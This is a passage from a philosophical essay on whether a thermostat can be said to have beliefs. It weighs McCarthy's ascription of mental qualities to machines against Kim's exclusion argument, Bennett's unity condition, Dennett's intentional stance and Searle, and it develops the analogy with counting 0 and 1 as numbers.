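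The two descriptions may still conflict over what causes what. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into the causal exclusion argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents as four principles that are plausible separately but seem inconsistent together. The principles are that some events have mental causes, that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause, that mental causes are distinct from physical ones, and that no event has more than one sufficient cause at a time, apart from rare coincidences such as a match and lightning setting fire to the same house. When the thermostat's contact closes at reading 3, the bending of the strip is sufficient to close it. If the belief that the room is too cold is distinct from the strip's state, the argument implies that the belief doesn't help close the contact.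 This supports the claim that the belief is causally idle, but not the claim that the thermostat lacks it.

One reply is to deny that the belief is distinct from the physical state. Kim himself did this for the mind in general, identifying a woman's hunger with one bodily state and a shark's hunger with another. Other philosophers change the account of causation, for example by requiring a cause to make a difference to its effect. Suppose a window blows open and the room drops from 19.5°C to 18°C, so the contact closes. If the strip hadn't cooled to exactly 18°C, it might have cooled to 18.1°C, and the contact would have closed anyway. But if the thermostat hadn't come to believe that the room was too cold, the contact would have stayed open. The belief therefore looks like a better candidate for the cause than the strip's exact curl. However, the strip's being curled past the 19°C position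 is just as good a candidate, and that is a physical state.

The exclusion argument may also rule out ordinary physical causes. If the strip's bending leaves no causal role for the belief, then the motion of the strip's atoms seems to leave no causal role for the bending. Kim replied that the cases differ because a whole can have causal powers that none of its parts have. A 10 kg table moves a scale to 10 kg, which neither its 6 kg top nor its 4 kg pedestal can do alone. His critics answered that the top and the pedestal can do it together.

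Kim (1990), in *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa*, also holds a more lenient principle, that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. He returns to Malcolm's question with it and answers that the same behaviour can have both a mechanistic and a purposive explanation, provided they aren't both complete and independent. McCarthy could accept this, because he assigns the thermostat's beliefs by a rule that starts from its physical state, so an explanation by those beliefs depends on the mechanism. *Mechanism and purpose*, a defence of teleology in nature, rejects Kim's principle. On this view, a mechanistic explanation shows how a mechanism produces an effect, a teleological one shows how a means serves a goal, and each is complete in its own right. Even if that's correct, it would show at most that the thermostat has a goal, and a further argument would be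 needed to show that it has beliefs.

### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, asks why we should ever explain behaviour by thoughts and wants, given that chemical explanations go deeper, apply more widely and can be more precise. He doesn't find it credible to answer that some animal movements have no chemical explanation. He accepts that we often don't know the chemical explanation, but hopes for a better answer than that. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he discusses a third answer, that we need no justification because we are free to look at things however we like. He thinks Dennett often sounds as if he holds this view.

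Bennett answers that mental explanations can group together behaviours that have nothing else in common. An animal looking for food may run, dig, climb, swim or keep perfectly still, and it responds to many different sights, smells and sounds. Each episode has a chemical explanation, but no single chemical explanation covers all of them and nothing else. The explanation "it does what it thinks will get it food" does cover them, and it lets us predict that the animal will go after a particular rabbit even if we can't say how.

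He turns this into a requirement, which he calls the unity condition. A system genuinely has beliefs and goals only if some class of its inputs and outputs meets two demands:

- A single mental account covers the whole class: on each occasion, the system did what it thought was the way to get a certain kind of thing.
- No single mechanistic generalization covers the class.

Bennett calls a generalization mechanistic when all its inputs are of one sensory kind and all its outputs are of one motor kind. Inputs that differ only in the values of a few parameters still count as one kind. "Evidence that there is food nearby" isn't a sensory kind, because a smell and a rustle in the grass can both be evidence of food.

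Bennett's thermostat is set to 68°F and could be described as doing what it can to keep the room close to that temperature. Bennett instead says that its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. This covers the same behaviour with one kind of input and one kind of output, without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal. Turning the dial only changes a parameter. Bennett concludes that the mechanistic account should prevail and that the mental one is false, although it may be interesting for philosophical purposes.

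"False" is a surprisingly strong word for a description that fits everything the thermostat does. Bennett uses it because he assumes that belief and desire are essentially explanatory concepts. If so, a state that explains no more than the mechanism does isn't a belief. But someone who rejects this assumption could accept the rest of his analysis and conclude only that the thermostat has beliefs that add nothing to the mechanical explanation.

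Bennett gives the example of a chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly. The chameleon seems to want the fly and to think that this is how to get it. Suppose we then discover that one fairly simple mechanism links the fly's position to the tongue's movement. Bennett thinks it would be natural to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!", and he takes the plausibility of this response as evidence for the unity condition.

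A less flattering explanation for the response is that people lose interest in any ability once they know how it works. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter reported a "theorem" about progress in AI: once somebody has programmed a mental function, people soon stop regarding it as an essential ingredient of real thinking, and the core of intelligence becomes whatever nobody has programmed yet. Searle's remark about the robot fits this pattern closely. If that explanation is right, people's disappointment with the chameleon is weak evidence about whether it has one mechanism or many. Bennett would have better evidence if people stopped attributing beliefs when the mechanism was simple but not when it was complicated, and Hofstadter's observation suggests that they stop in both cases.

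Unlike Hofstadter's pattern, Bennett's condition doesn't depend on what people know. Davidson took Bennett to mean that a creature could lose its entitlement to beliefs when somebody discovered that it had a single mechanism. Bennett replied that what matters is whether there is a single mechanism, not whether we know about it. Under this condition, a manufacturer couldn't give a thermostat beliefs by hiding its mechanism.

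Another philosopher, Christopher Peacocke, objected that the condition would deny beliefs to any creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett answered that such a creature meets the condition if it makes its one kind of movement in response to a wide variety of clues. If it responds to only one kind of stimulus, he is happy to say that it has no thoughts about flies. So a thermostat fails the condition because its switch responds to only one kind of input, not because it has only one switch.

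Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, doubted that the condition could distinguish genuine beliefs from a manner of speaking. He said that a concept one theorist finds unifying is, to another, inflated shorthand for a list of tropisms, which are simple automatic responses. Someone who dislikes the phrase "wants food" can always list the responses instead, such as digging in response to one smell and running in response to a certain rustle. Dennett thinks we can always, in principle, give up mental terms and describe only the physical mechanism.

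Bennett answers that a list of past responses gives us no reason to expect any particular new one. But some unifying generalizations don't either. He imagines a man, Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. By coincidence, these are exactly the cities Joe knows whose governments have a ward system. The generalization about wards is true, but it doesn't explain why Joe hates Detroit or predict whether he will hate the next city with wards. "It seeks food" does better only if there is a reason why one animal has so many food-getting mechanisms. Bennett suggests evolution or the animal's ability to learn, and says a designer who gave the animal those mechanisms so that it would get food would also be a good enough reason.

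### Three models, one set of beliefs

McCarthy has a possible reply to Bennett, because he thought ascribing beliefs was most useful for describing thermostats as a class, and designers have built thermostats in very different ways. Two other models can be set to 20°C like the bimetal one but work differently. In the mercury model, a metal coil tilts a small glass tube as the room cools, until a drop of mercury runs to one end and connects two wires. In the digital model, a chip measures the electrical resistance of a sensor, converts it to a number and compares that number with the setting.

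| | Bimetal | Mercury | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes with the temperature | the curl of a strip | the tilt of a tube | the resistance of a sensor |
| State for "The room is too cold" | strip at or past its 19°C position | tube at or past its 19°C angle | stored number of 19.0 or less |
| What keeps the heater on at 19.5°C, rising | a magnet | the weight of the mercury at the low end | one bit in the chip's memory |
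| A typical fault | dirt on the contact | a tube that isn't level | a wrong number in the calibration |

A landlord might have sixty flats with a mixture of the three models. A tenant complains that the heating is off, although the dial is at 20°C and the flat is at 17°C. The landlord finds a lamp just below the thermostat and says, "It thinks the room is warm because of the lamp." That diagnosis works for every model, and so does the prediction that the heating will come on soon after someone moves the lamp. The landlord couldn't have got a diagnosis that general from a theory of mercury drops, since most of the flats may not contain any. Someone could know everything about the bimetal strip without knowing what it has in common with the chip.

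This answers Bennett only in part. His condition is about a single system's behaviour, and McCarthy is right that a description can also be useful because it unites many systems. But Bennett's replacement for the mental description doesn't mention strips or mercury either. "The switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees" is true of all three models at the same setting, so even the whole family has one kind of input and one kind of output. Similarly, we can explain all of Dennett's alarm clocks from the design stance without supposing that any of them believes it's seven o'clock.

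The landlord does need a description that ignores the materials, but it doesn't have to be a mental one. He could say the thermostat is registering 23°C because of the lamp, and it's hard to see what he would lose by saying "registering" instead of "thinks".

### What a complete listing doesn't tell us

McCarthy has a much better case for ascribing beliefs to computer programs than to thermostats. He supposes that we have a program's complete listing. We could then find out what the program will do in any environment by simulating the program and the environment, without using the concept of belief. He still gives six reasons for ascribing beliefs to the program.

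Suppose the program dispatches delivery vans, and at 10:40 it sends one the long way round. The listing shows how the program works but not what state it is in at 10:40, and "it believes the bridge is closed" may be the easiest way to express what we know about that state. A simulation might not help because, as McCarthy notes, it could be a billion times too slow, or we might not know enough about the environment, here the traffic, to set it up. We may also want to establish something general, such as that the program never sends a van over a bridge it believes is closed, and no finite number of simulated mornings would establish that.

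His other reasons concern the people who work with the program. Its beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the details of its code, and they are probably close to what its designer had in mind. Someone fixing the program can start by identifying its false belief about the bridge, then read only enough of the code to see how the program represents that belief and where it came from. If a new version behaves differently, the best way to describe the change may be that it now believes the radio's traffic reports.

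McCarthy used the debugging method on his own house when it was too hot upstairs. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A valve had stuck, so the controller couldn't turn off the hot water. The mental terms helped to organize the search, though "reading too low" would have worked as well here.

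A person can know how a system works without knowing what state it is in. This makes no difference for a thermostat with its cover off, because its state is visible at a glance. But it matters for the van program, because rereading the listing won't show what state the program is in.

McCarthy takes this to an extreme with robots that live in the game of Life. Life is a grid of cells that are each on or off, and a simple rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. John Conway and Bill Gosper showed that patterns of cells can work as computers and reproduce themselves. McCarthy imagines such patterns programmed to study their world, cooperate and compete. They can know all of its physics and even its exact initial state, but they can only simulate it more slowly than it runs, so their simulation never reaches the present, let alone the future.

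No shortcut for prediction would work for every pattern either, because someone could design a robot that used it to predict its own next action and then did something else. McCarthy claims, though he admits he doesn't know how to prove it, that a successful robot in this world would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the other robots. If he's right, someone living inside the world being described would still need mental descriptions, even if they knew the mechanism perfectly.

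Almost none of McCarthy's six reasons for using mental descriptions apply to the thermostat, because its state is easy to see, its behaviour is easy to calculate, and it has no long program listing to misunderstand. McCarthy also calls all six reasons epistemological, meaning that they come from limits on what we can find out and use. A critic could therefore say that beliefs are only an aid for limited minds, and that a mind without those limits wouldn't find any.

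### The Martian who predicts every particle

In an objection to Dennett, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined beings from Mars so intelligent that we are to them as simple thermostats are to clever engineers. They can predict everything we do from the motions of particles, without ever treating anyone as having beliefs. For example, they know days ahead which ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average. If we are believers only for observers with our limitations, whether someone is a believer seems to depend on who is observing.

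Dennett answers that these Martians would be missing something perfectly objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and correctly predict his finger movements on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. Countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see that has missed a real pattern. Dennett compares this Martian to someone who knows one spark plug in complete detail but hasn't understood the engine, because they don't realize that other devices would work in the same socket.

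He also describes a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both hear Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the route. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian, because the human knew nothing about the route.

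A Martian could repeat the calculation for all the other ways of placing the order and notice that the market always ends up the same. But it would then have found the very pattern Dennett describes. Dennett adds that the Martians must have the concept of belief, even if they might not apply it to us, because beings who make predictions and communicate them must see themselves as having beliefs.

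Dennett holds that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective matter. He rejects the idea that something could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks beliefs disappear once the mechanism is known, but it gives very little support to the claim that a thermostat has beliefs. The engineer already knows that many different curls of the strip will close the contact and that other models would do the same job, so there isn't much of a pattern for her to miss without the mental description. Dennett calls the mental interpretation of a simple thermostat a handy and mostly harmless crutch for people who aren't mechanically minded.

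### Would a complete neuroscience abolish beliefs?

The parity argument is that if a known mechanism rules out beliefs in a thermostat, it should rule them out in people too. Suppose neuroscientists finish their work and can trace every human movement to earlier states of nerves and muscles. If only ignorance of the mechanism justifies mental descriptions, we would then have to stop saying that these neuroscientists believe they have finished. If the existence of a mechanism excludes beliefs whether or not we know about it, then nobody has beliefs even now, because people already have nervous systems. Hardly anyone will accept either conclusion, so the premise that leads to it must be wrong.

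Searle can't defend his view by denying that people are mechanisms, because he says that a machine can obviously think, since we are machines of that kind. He argues instead that the human case was never an inference from behaviour. He is answering the objection that we know about other people's minds only from their behaviour, and that a computer could pass the same tests. For Searle, the issue is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, rather than how he knows they have them. He says it is no use to "feign anesthesia", because people who study the mind take for granted that mental states are real and knowable, just as physicists do with physical objects.

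On this view, human beliefs are among the facts that a science of the mind has to explain. They aren't a hypothesis that was introduced to explain bodily movements and could be withdrawn if a better explanation came along. A complete neuroscience would explain how the brain produces beliefs.

This is a reasonable answer for people, but it changes what Searle can say about the robot. If human beliefs survive a complete mechanistic explanation, then having such an explanation for the robot can't be why it lacks beliefs. For Searle, it lacks them because running a program isn't enough to give it intrinsic intentionality, the aboutness that real mental states have independently of any observer. His remark about accounting for the robot's behaviour makes more sense as a point about evidence. The behaviour was our only reason to think that the robot had a mind, and we lose that reason when we find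 another explanation. That is a good rule for weighing evidence, but losing our evidence that the robot has a mind doesn't show that it lacks one.

Dogs are a useful test of this reading. Searle gives two reasons why we naturally ascribe mental states to them: we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and we can see that they are made of similar stuff to us, with eyes, noses and skin. A complete neuroscience of dogs would remove the first reason. Searle presumably wouldn't conclude that dogs have no beliefs, so the second reason would have to be enough. In that case, the kind of mechanism a thermostat has counts against ascribing beliefs to it, whether or not anyone has looked inside one.

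The parity argument doesn't trouble Bennett, because he never thought beliefs and mechanisms were incompatible. He thinks a creature with beliefs must contain a very large number of mechanisms. Descartes had argued that no machine could cope with all the circumstances of life as well as human reason does, since it would need a separate organ for each kind of action. Bennett agrees that many mechanisms are needed, but he thinks brains have them, and he sees no reason why two mechanisms can't share most of their matter. Even if neuroscientists described every mechanism in a woman's brain, "she wants to catch the bus" would still unite her running, waving and shouting in a way that no single mechanism does.

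Of the three claims, then, only the claim that the mental description is idle holds, and only for some systems. The mental description doesn't contradict the mechanistic one, and knowing how something works doesn't by itself make it wrong to say that it has beliefs. But the redundancy objection holds for a single thermostat with its cover off, because the switching rule explains anything that beliefs would explain at least as well. The objection fails for the van program, even if we have every line of its code. Whether an idle description can still be true depends on whether beliefs have to explain something, as Bennett assumes. McCarthy doesn't share this assumption for the simplest cases, and he attributes beliefs to the thermostat for the sake of the general theory, much as mathematicians count 0 and 1 as numbers.

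## The analogy with zero and one

The comparison seems to date from April 1980, when McCarthy drafted a comment on Searle's article about minds and programs. He gave two reasons for saying that a thermostat has beliefs. One is that it helps children predict what the thermostat will do. If someone tells a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child can use what she knows about fooling people to work out that the furnace will go off.

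The other reason is that a formal theory of belief has to cover simple cases as well as interesting ones. Giving beliefs to thermostats is like including 0 and 1 in the number system, even though we don't need a number system, or even the concept of a set, to deal with a set that has no members or just one.

The candle example doesn't persuade an engineer who has seen the metal strip. The number analogy should still persuade her, because it implies that even if she doesn't need the thermostat's beliefs, that is no reason to leave them out.

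### Later versions

McCarthy's most colourful version of the analogy is in a May 1983 draft for the *Psychology Today* article. He writes that if we only ever thought about sets with one member, we wouldn't bother with the concept of number. He adds that most languages treat one differently from larger numbers, and that people began to consider zero a number only in the eighteenth century. (English uses the singular for "one thermostat" but the plural for both "two thermostats" and "zero thermostats".) The thermostat is like the number one, and a stone would be like zero. The thermostat is a limiting case, the simplest member of a family, and we include it because it makes the theory of the family clearer.

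By the August draft, McCarthy had cut this to two sentences. He wrote that nobody would need a concept of belief just for thermostats, or a concept of number just for zero and one. He dropped the stone, the history, and the reason for the comparison, so the draft no longer explains why either concept should cover these simple cases.

In his December 1987 note on Searle, McCarthy uses the analogy against the redundancy objection. He says that excluding the simple cases would take "arbitrary and ugly rules", like those we would need to exclude 0 and 1 from the number system. But in the same note he retreats to "weak" mental qualities. If his argument succeeds, it shows that the thermostat has weak beliefs and leaves open whether it has the kind people have.

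McCarthy (1990) gives the fullest version of the analogy in a position paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*. He says that numbers are irrelevant to someone who cares mainly about empty sets and one-member sets, but that someone who cares about the number system loses "clarity and uniformity" by omitting 0 and 1. McCarthy (2006) still uses the analogy in a draft handbook article, *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, but he drops the belief that the room is OK and allows the thermostat only two possible beliefs, too hot and too cold.

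### What arithmetic loses without 0 and 1

We can easily check the claim about clarity and uniformity by removing 0 and 1 from the whole numbers, so that counting starts at 2.

Subtraction suffers first. 7 − 4 is still 3, but 5 − 5 and 3 − 2 no longer have answers. A subtraction now works only if the first number is larger than the second by at least 2. With 0 and 1 back in place, it works whenever the first number is at least as large as the second. (3 − 5 still has no answer. That takes negative numbers.)

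If the smallest number is 2, addition and multiplication lose their neutral elements, the numbers that leave others unchanged. Zero is neutral for addition, since 7 + 0 is 7, and one is neutral for multiplication, since 7 × 1 is 7. Adding or multiplying two numbers that are both at least 2 always gives a result larger than either of them, so none of the remaining numbers is neutral.

The damage is clearest in a rule for counting two overlapping sets:

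|A∪B| = |A| + |B| − |A∩B|

Here |A| is the number of things in A, A∪B contains everything in A or B or both, and A∩B contains only what is in both. We subtract the overlap because adding |A| and |B| counts it twice. Suppose the landlord with the sixty flats keeps one list of flats whose tenants complain of cold and another of flats whose tenants complain of damp, and wants to know how many flats to visit.

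| Week | Cold | Damp | On both lists | Flats to visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 8 | 5, 8, 9 | 5, 8 | 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 |
| 2 | 2, 5, 8 | 8, 9 | 8 | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 |
| 3 | 2, 5, 8 | 9, 11 | none | 3 + 2 − 0 = 5 |
| 4 | 2, 5, 8 | 9 | none | 3 + 1 − 0 = 4 |

Without 0 and 1, the rule covers only the first week. The landlord would need separate instructions for weeks when the lists share no flat, weeks when they share one flat, and weeks when only one flat makes a particular complaint. He needs the number 0 to have one rule for every week, though he can see without it that no flat is on both lists in week 3.

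Being able to describe something without a concept is no reason to deny that the concept applies to it, which is enough to defeat the simplest form of the redundancy objection. Banning every concept we can do without would exclude far more than the simple cases. A logician can say that a list has two flats without using the number 2, by saying that it has a flat, that it has a different flat, and that every flat on it is one of those. The same method works for sixty flats, though the sentence would be extremely long. McCarthy similarly concedes in the 1979 text that ascribing mental qualities is perhaps never logically required, even for humans.

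But including a limiting case can also cause problems, which the analogy leaves out. If 6 ÷ 0 had an answer, multiplying it by 0 would have to give 6, but any number multiplied by 0 gives 0. 0 ÷ 0 has the opposite problem, because every number would be a correct answer. Nor can we cancel a zero from both sides of an equation, since 3 × 0 = 5 × 0 and 3 isn't 5. Many theorems therefore contain the words "for any number except zero". Mathematicians accept this because zero removes many more problems than it causes. A similar argument for including the thermostat would have to consider both the exceptions this creates and the ones it removes.

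### How one and zero became numbers

In the 1990 and 2006 papers, McCarthy uses the analogy to answer "finicky" philosophers who won't ascribe any mental qualities to a system unless it has a full human mind, rather than to answer the redundancy objection. He compares them to someone who omits 0 and 1 because we don't need numbers to count such small sets. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because these philosophers think that something with three possible beliefs and no other mental life isn't the kind of thing that can believe, not that its beliefs are unnecessary. They would still think so if engineers found the beliefs indispensable. Their counterpart in arithmetic would be someone who thinks that "number" means several, which was the standard view for most of the history of European mathematics.

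Book VII of Euclid's *Elements* (around 300 BC) defines a number as a multitude composed of units. One thing isn't a multitude, so under this definition the first number is two, and one is the unit that numbers consist of.

Euclid did not count one as a number, so he had to do some extra work. If we start with 9 and 6 and keep subtracting the smaller number from the larger, the first subtraction leaves 3, which goes into 6 exactly, so 3 is the greatest number that divides both. If we start with 9 and 4 instead, we get 5 and then 1. A modern textbook covers both cases with a single theorem, which gives a greatest common divisor of 3 for the first pair and 1 for the second. Euclid has one proposition for pairs that come down to the unit and another for pairs that don't. Later in the same book he proves a rule about proportions for numbers, and six propositions after that he proves it again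 with the unit in place of one of the numbers. McCarthy could have cited these propositions as examples of the ugly rules he describes.

Simon Stevin, a Flemish engineer and mathematician, argued in *L'Arithmétique* (1585) that one is a number. He said that a part is of the same material as the whole, as a piece of bread is bread, so one is a number because it is part of a multitude of units. He also argued that taking no number away from 3 leaves 3, so if one weren't a number, taking 1 from 3 would also leave 3.

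Neither argument is very good. A soldier is part of an army without being an army, and a follower of Euclid could say that whoever takes 1 from 3 takes away a unit, which is not the same as taking away nothing. Stevin's new theory of number probably did more for his case. He took a number to be whatever expresses the quantity of a thing. That included fractions and the square root of 2, so it would have been strange to leave out 1. The thermostat analogy needs a reason of this kind. However, Stevin didn't count zero as a number. He compared it to the point where a line begins, which isn't part of the line.

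Indian mathematicians were treating zero as a number by 628, when the astronomer Brahmagupta gave rules for calculating with zero and with positive and negative numbers, which he called fortunes and debts. A fortune minus itself is zero, zero minus zero is zero, and any number times zero is zero. He did not find a working rule for division by zero. He said that zero divided by zero is zero, and he left other numbers divided by zero as fractions with a zero underneath, without giving them a value. In the ninth century Mahavira held that dividing a number by zero leaves it unchanged, and in the twelfth Bhaskara held that the result is infinite. Indian mathematicians therefore used zero for centuries while still disagreeing about how to divide by it.

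McCarthy's claim that people began to consider zero a number only in the eighteenth century is therefore wrong by more than a thousand years. The eighteenth century is a much better rough date for when European mathematicians stopped being uneasy about zero. Fibonacci's *Liber Abaci* (1202) taught Europeans the nine Indian figures and, separately, the sign 0. In the early seventeenth century, Thomas Harriot and René Descartes wrote equations with only zero on one side. By 1770, when Leonhard Euler published his algebra textbook, zero had an ordinary place between the positive and negative numbers. The mistake doesn't hurt the analogy, which depends only on educated people having once found it natural to leave these numbers out.

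### Looking for the rules of belief

Arithmetic has rules about larger numbers that break down if we remove 0 and 1. Which rules about people and complicated machines would similarly break down if we removed thermostats?

The obvious candidate is the principle of rationality, which McCarthy states as "It will do what it thinks will achieve its goals." It applies to a thermostat as well as to a person, but if it is true of every believer, it remains true when we exclude thermostats. Subtraction is different because subtracting 2 from 3, both of which we kept, gives a number that we excluded. Inference, which produces new beliefs from old ones, is perhaps the closest thing to an arithmetical operation in a theory of belief. A woman who believes that the heating is off, and that rooms get cold when the heating is off, can infer that her room will get cold. The result is another of her own beliefs,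 so excluding thermostats doesn't affect the inference.

In his 1990 paper, McCarthy distinguishes four levels at which a machine might use logic. A machine at the first level contains no sentences, and its beliefs are implicit in its state. A second-level program stores its beliefs as sentences but mostly draws conclusions from them by special-purpose rules. Third-level programs use ordinary logical deduction, though their sentences are only true within a narrow domain. The fourth level, which was still a goal in 1990, would have general facts about the world that any program could use. The thermostat belongs to the first level, and the laws of deduction apply only at later levels. The four levels are a classification of machines, and the higher ones don't depend on the first.

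One could also argue that a thermostat has beliefs by starting with a more complex system and simplifying it. McCarthy (1996), in *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?*, says that we have to understand the mind "a feature at a time", and that some systems have only a few beliefs and no belief that they have them. Suppose we start with the program that dispatches delivery vans and remove roads from its map until only one bridge is left, which it takes to be open or closed. It would be odd to say that the program stopped having beliefs when we removed one particular road. The final program isn't much more complicated than a thermostat, so a rule that counted one as having beliefs but not the other might well look arbitrary.

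But we can also make a man bald one hair at a time, and that doesn't make baldness a kind of hairiness. A gradual route shows that there is no sharp boundary, but the two ends can still be clearly different. A rule that excludes thermostats also doesn't have to set a minimum number of beliefs. Bennett's unity condition excludes them because a single mechanism explains everything they do. Whether or not he is right, his rule takes only a couple of sentences to state, and he has a reason for it.

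McCarthy wanted a theory of belief in order to build machines that reason about the beliefs of others, and this purpose provides the best case for the analogy. Suppose a household robot finds a family shivering at 17°C. The father is looking for a repairman's number because he believes that the boiler has broken. The thermostat is registering 23°C because somebody put a lamp under it. The robot could handle both problems with one rule: if something is acting on a false belief, find out what misled it and correct that. It would show the father that the boiler works, and it would move the lamp. If its designers allowed it to ascribe beliefs only to people, it would need another rule for thermostats, probably a third for smoke alarms, and a test for choosing between them, a difficulty quite like the landlord's with his lists.

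Counting the thermostat as a believer would complicate other rules, though. "If someone has a false belief, tell them the truth" usually works with people but never with thermostats. Many logicians who formalize belief also assume that anyone who believes something believes that they believe it, and the thermostat has no beliefs about itself. But these rules already have exceptions. Nobody can correct a dog's or a baby's false belief by telling it the truth, and people don't always know what they believe. We would need a complete theory of belief, in versions with and without thermostats, to tell which is simpler overall.

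McCarthy had no formal theory of mental qualities. In his 1980 comment, he says that the beliefs we ascribe should satisfy axioms like those in his 1979 paper, but that paper presents its axioms as illustrations, not as a serious proposal. He regretted not having a proper formal theory, partly because AI programs would need one, and partly because readers would otherwise argue about whether he had described mental qualities correctly instead of studying a theory's formal properties. He hoped the subject would develop as the foundations of mathematics had. Mathematicians had once fought over whether to accept classical proofs or only those allowed by intuitionism, a stricter view on which a mathematical object exists only if someone can construct it. They had mostly moved on to technical study of both systems and the relations between them.

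The comparison with numbers therefore uses a finished theory to support a claim about one that hardly existed. Anyone could check that 0 and 1 simplify arithmetic by doing the sums. The claim that thermostats simplify the theory of belief was a prediction. It was a reasonable one for someone starting a research programme, but making the prediction isn't evidence that it is true.

Another reason for starting with thermostats doesn't depend on having the theory. The intentional stance is most useful when it is our only way of expressing what we know about a system. But McCarthy (1983) points out in *Notes on article for Psychology Today* that if we made this part of its definition, the stance would always be mysterious. So he studies systems that we can also understand physically. This is sensible, just as it is sensible for the landlord to try his counting rule on lists so short that he can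 see the answer. With a thermostat, we can see how the belief we ascribe to it relates to the state of the strip. This is a reason to study thermostats as though they had beliefs, which could teach us a lot even if they had none.

### Why 1 is not a prime number

Mathematicians don't always include the simplest case. For example, they no longer count 1 as a prime number. A prime is often described as a number that only 1 and itself divide exactly, like 2, 3, 5 and 7, and 1 fits that description and looks like its limiting case. Some mathematicians did count 1 as prime, including Christian Goldbach in the 1742 letter to Euler that contains his conjecture about sums of primes. D. N. Lehmer's table of primes, published in 1914, also begins with 1.

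Today's mathematicians exclude 1 from the primes mainly because of unique factorization. Every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order. For example, the only way to write 12 as a product of primes is 2 × 2 × 3. If 1 were prime, 12 would also be 1 × 2 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 × 3, and so on, and the theorem would have to be about "primes other than 1". The usual method of finding primes, which takes each prime in turn and crosses out its larger multiples, would also fail. Every whole number above 1 is a multiple of 1, so the first step would cross out all of them.

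One counts as a whole number but not as a prime, in both cases because the rules work out better that way. This is consistent with letting the theory decide, as McCarthy also proposes, but it means we can't conclude that something belongs in a family just because it is the simplest case. We have to look at the particular family. Believers might turn out to be like the whole numbers, which include the simplest case, or like the primes, which don't.

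The number 1 isn't prime, but mathematicians often treat it as the product of no primes, which extends unique factorization to every positive whole number. A theory can therefore cover a simple case by giving it none of what the theory describes. McCarthy does this in the May 1983 draft, where he compares a stone to zero. A stone has no beliefs under his economy criterion, so his theory assigns it an empty set of beliefs. Someone who agrees that a theory of belief should cover thermostats could say that it should assign them no beliefs either.

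The analogy doesn't settle whether a thermostat is more like 1 or more like 0. A thermostat has three possible beliefs by McCarthy's criteria for a good belief predicate, and none by Bennett's unity condition. The analogy removes one bad reason for choosing Bennett's condition, but we have to decide between the two on other grounds.

### Would "belief" have to change its meaning?

Searle considered something close to the analogy in his 1980 reply to his critics, while answering the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. Minsky had suggested that prescientific ideas like "believe" would have no place in a future science of the mind. Searle replied that even if scientists replaced belief with a new category that put people and thermostats on a single continuum, people would still literally have beliefs, in our present sense of the word, and thermostats wouldn't.

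A mathematician in 1500 could have given the same reply about one. Even if my successors find a category that covers both the unit and multitudes of units, he might have said, one isn't a number in the sense in which we now use the word. He would have been right about his own usage, but the meaning of "number" later changed, and few people now would say that one itself changed with it. We say that one is a number and that Euclid's definition was too narrow for later mathematics. Nobody had to discover a new fact about single objects to reach this view, since people in ancient times could already tell when they had one of something. Similarly, we might one day have good reasons to classify a thermostat differently, even if we already know everything about how it works.

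However, if McCarthy is proposing to widen the word "believe", Searle's statement about the present concept could still be true, and the thermostat would believe that the room is too cold only in the new sense. The word would then no longer give the same information about a thermostat as about a person, which is hard to reconcile with the test of legitimacy that McCarthy set in 1979. A wider sense fits the weak beliefs of 1987 much better.

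He could instead deny that the present concept of belief excludes thermostats. Euclid's readers could look up his definition of number and see that it ruled out one, but there is no agreed definition of belief that Searle could cite. Usage doesn't settle the matter either, since the electric blanket's instructions use the word "think" but put it in quotation marks.

Numbers also differ from beliefs in a way that makes the history of mathematics a less reliable guide. The important facts about 1 are its relations to other numbers, and those stayed the same when its classification changed. Adding a unit to two gave three for Euclid as it does for us. Mathematicians could therefore decide whether to call 1 a number by asking which choice made their work easier. Searle thinks belief is a process in the world, like digestion, that either happens inside a thing or doesn't. If he is right, we can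 choose which word to use for a thermostat by convenience, but we have to look at the strip and its connection to the room to find out whether any of its states is about the temperature.

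## What the thermostat's state is about, and whether it can be mistaken

A belief has a content, which is what the believer takes to be true, and it can be false. A man who believes his train leaves at nine is wrong if it leaves at ten, because his belief is about the train. We can most easily find out whether a thermostat has any state like this by looking at a case where something goes wrong.

McCarthy's candle, which is supposed to fool the thermostat into thinking the room is too hot, is a good example. Suppose the dial is set to 20°C, the room is at 17°C and the heater is running. When a child holds a candle under the thermostat, the strip warms to 30°C and springs off the contact, and the heater stops while the room goes on cooling.

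For McCarthy to be right that the thermostat is fooled, it must have made a mistake. On what we can call the room reading, its belief is about the room, and it is mistaken because it believes that the room is too hot when the room is at 17°C. On the strip reading, its belief is about the strip, and it is correct because the strip is hot. It would be equally correct whether a lamp, a draught or a patch of sunlight had changed the strip's temperature.

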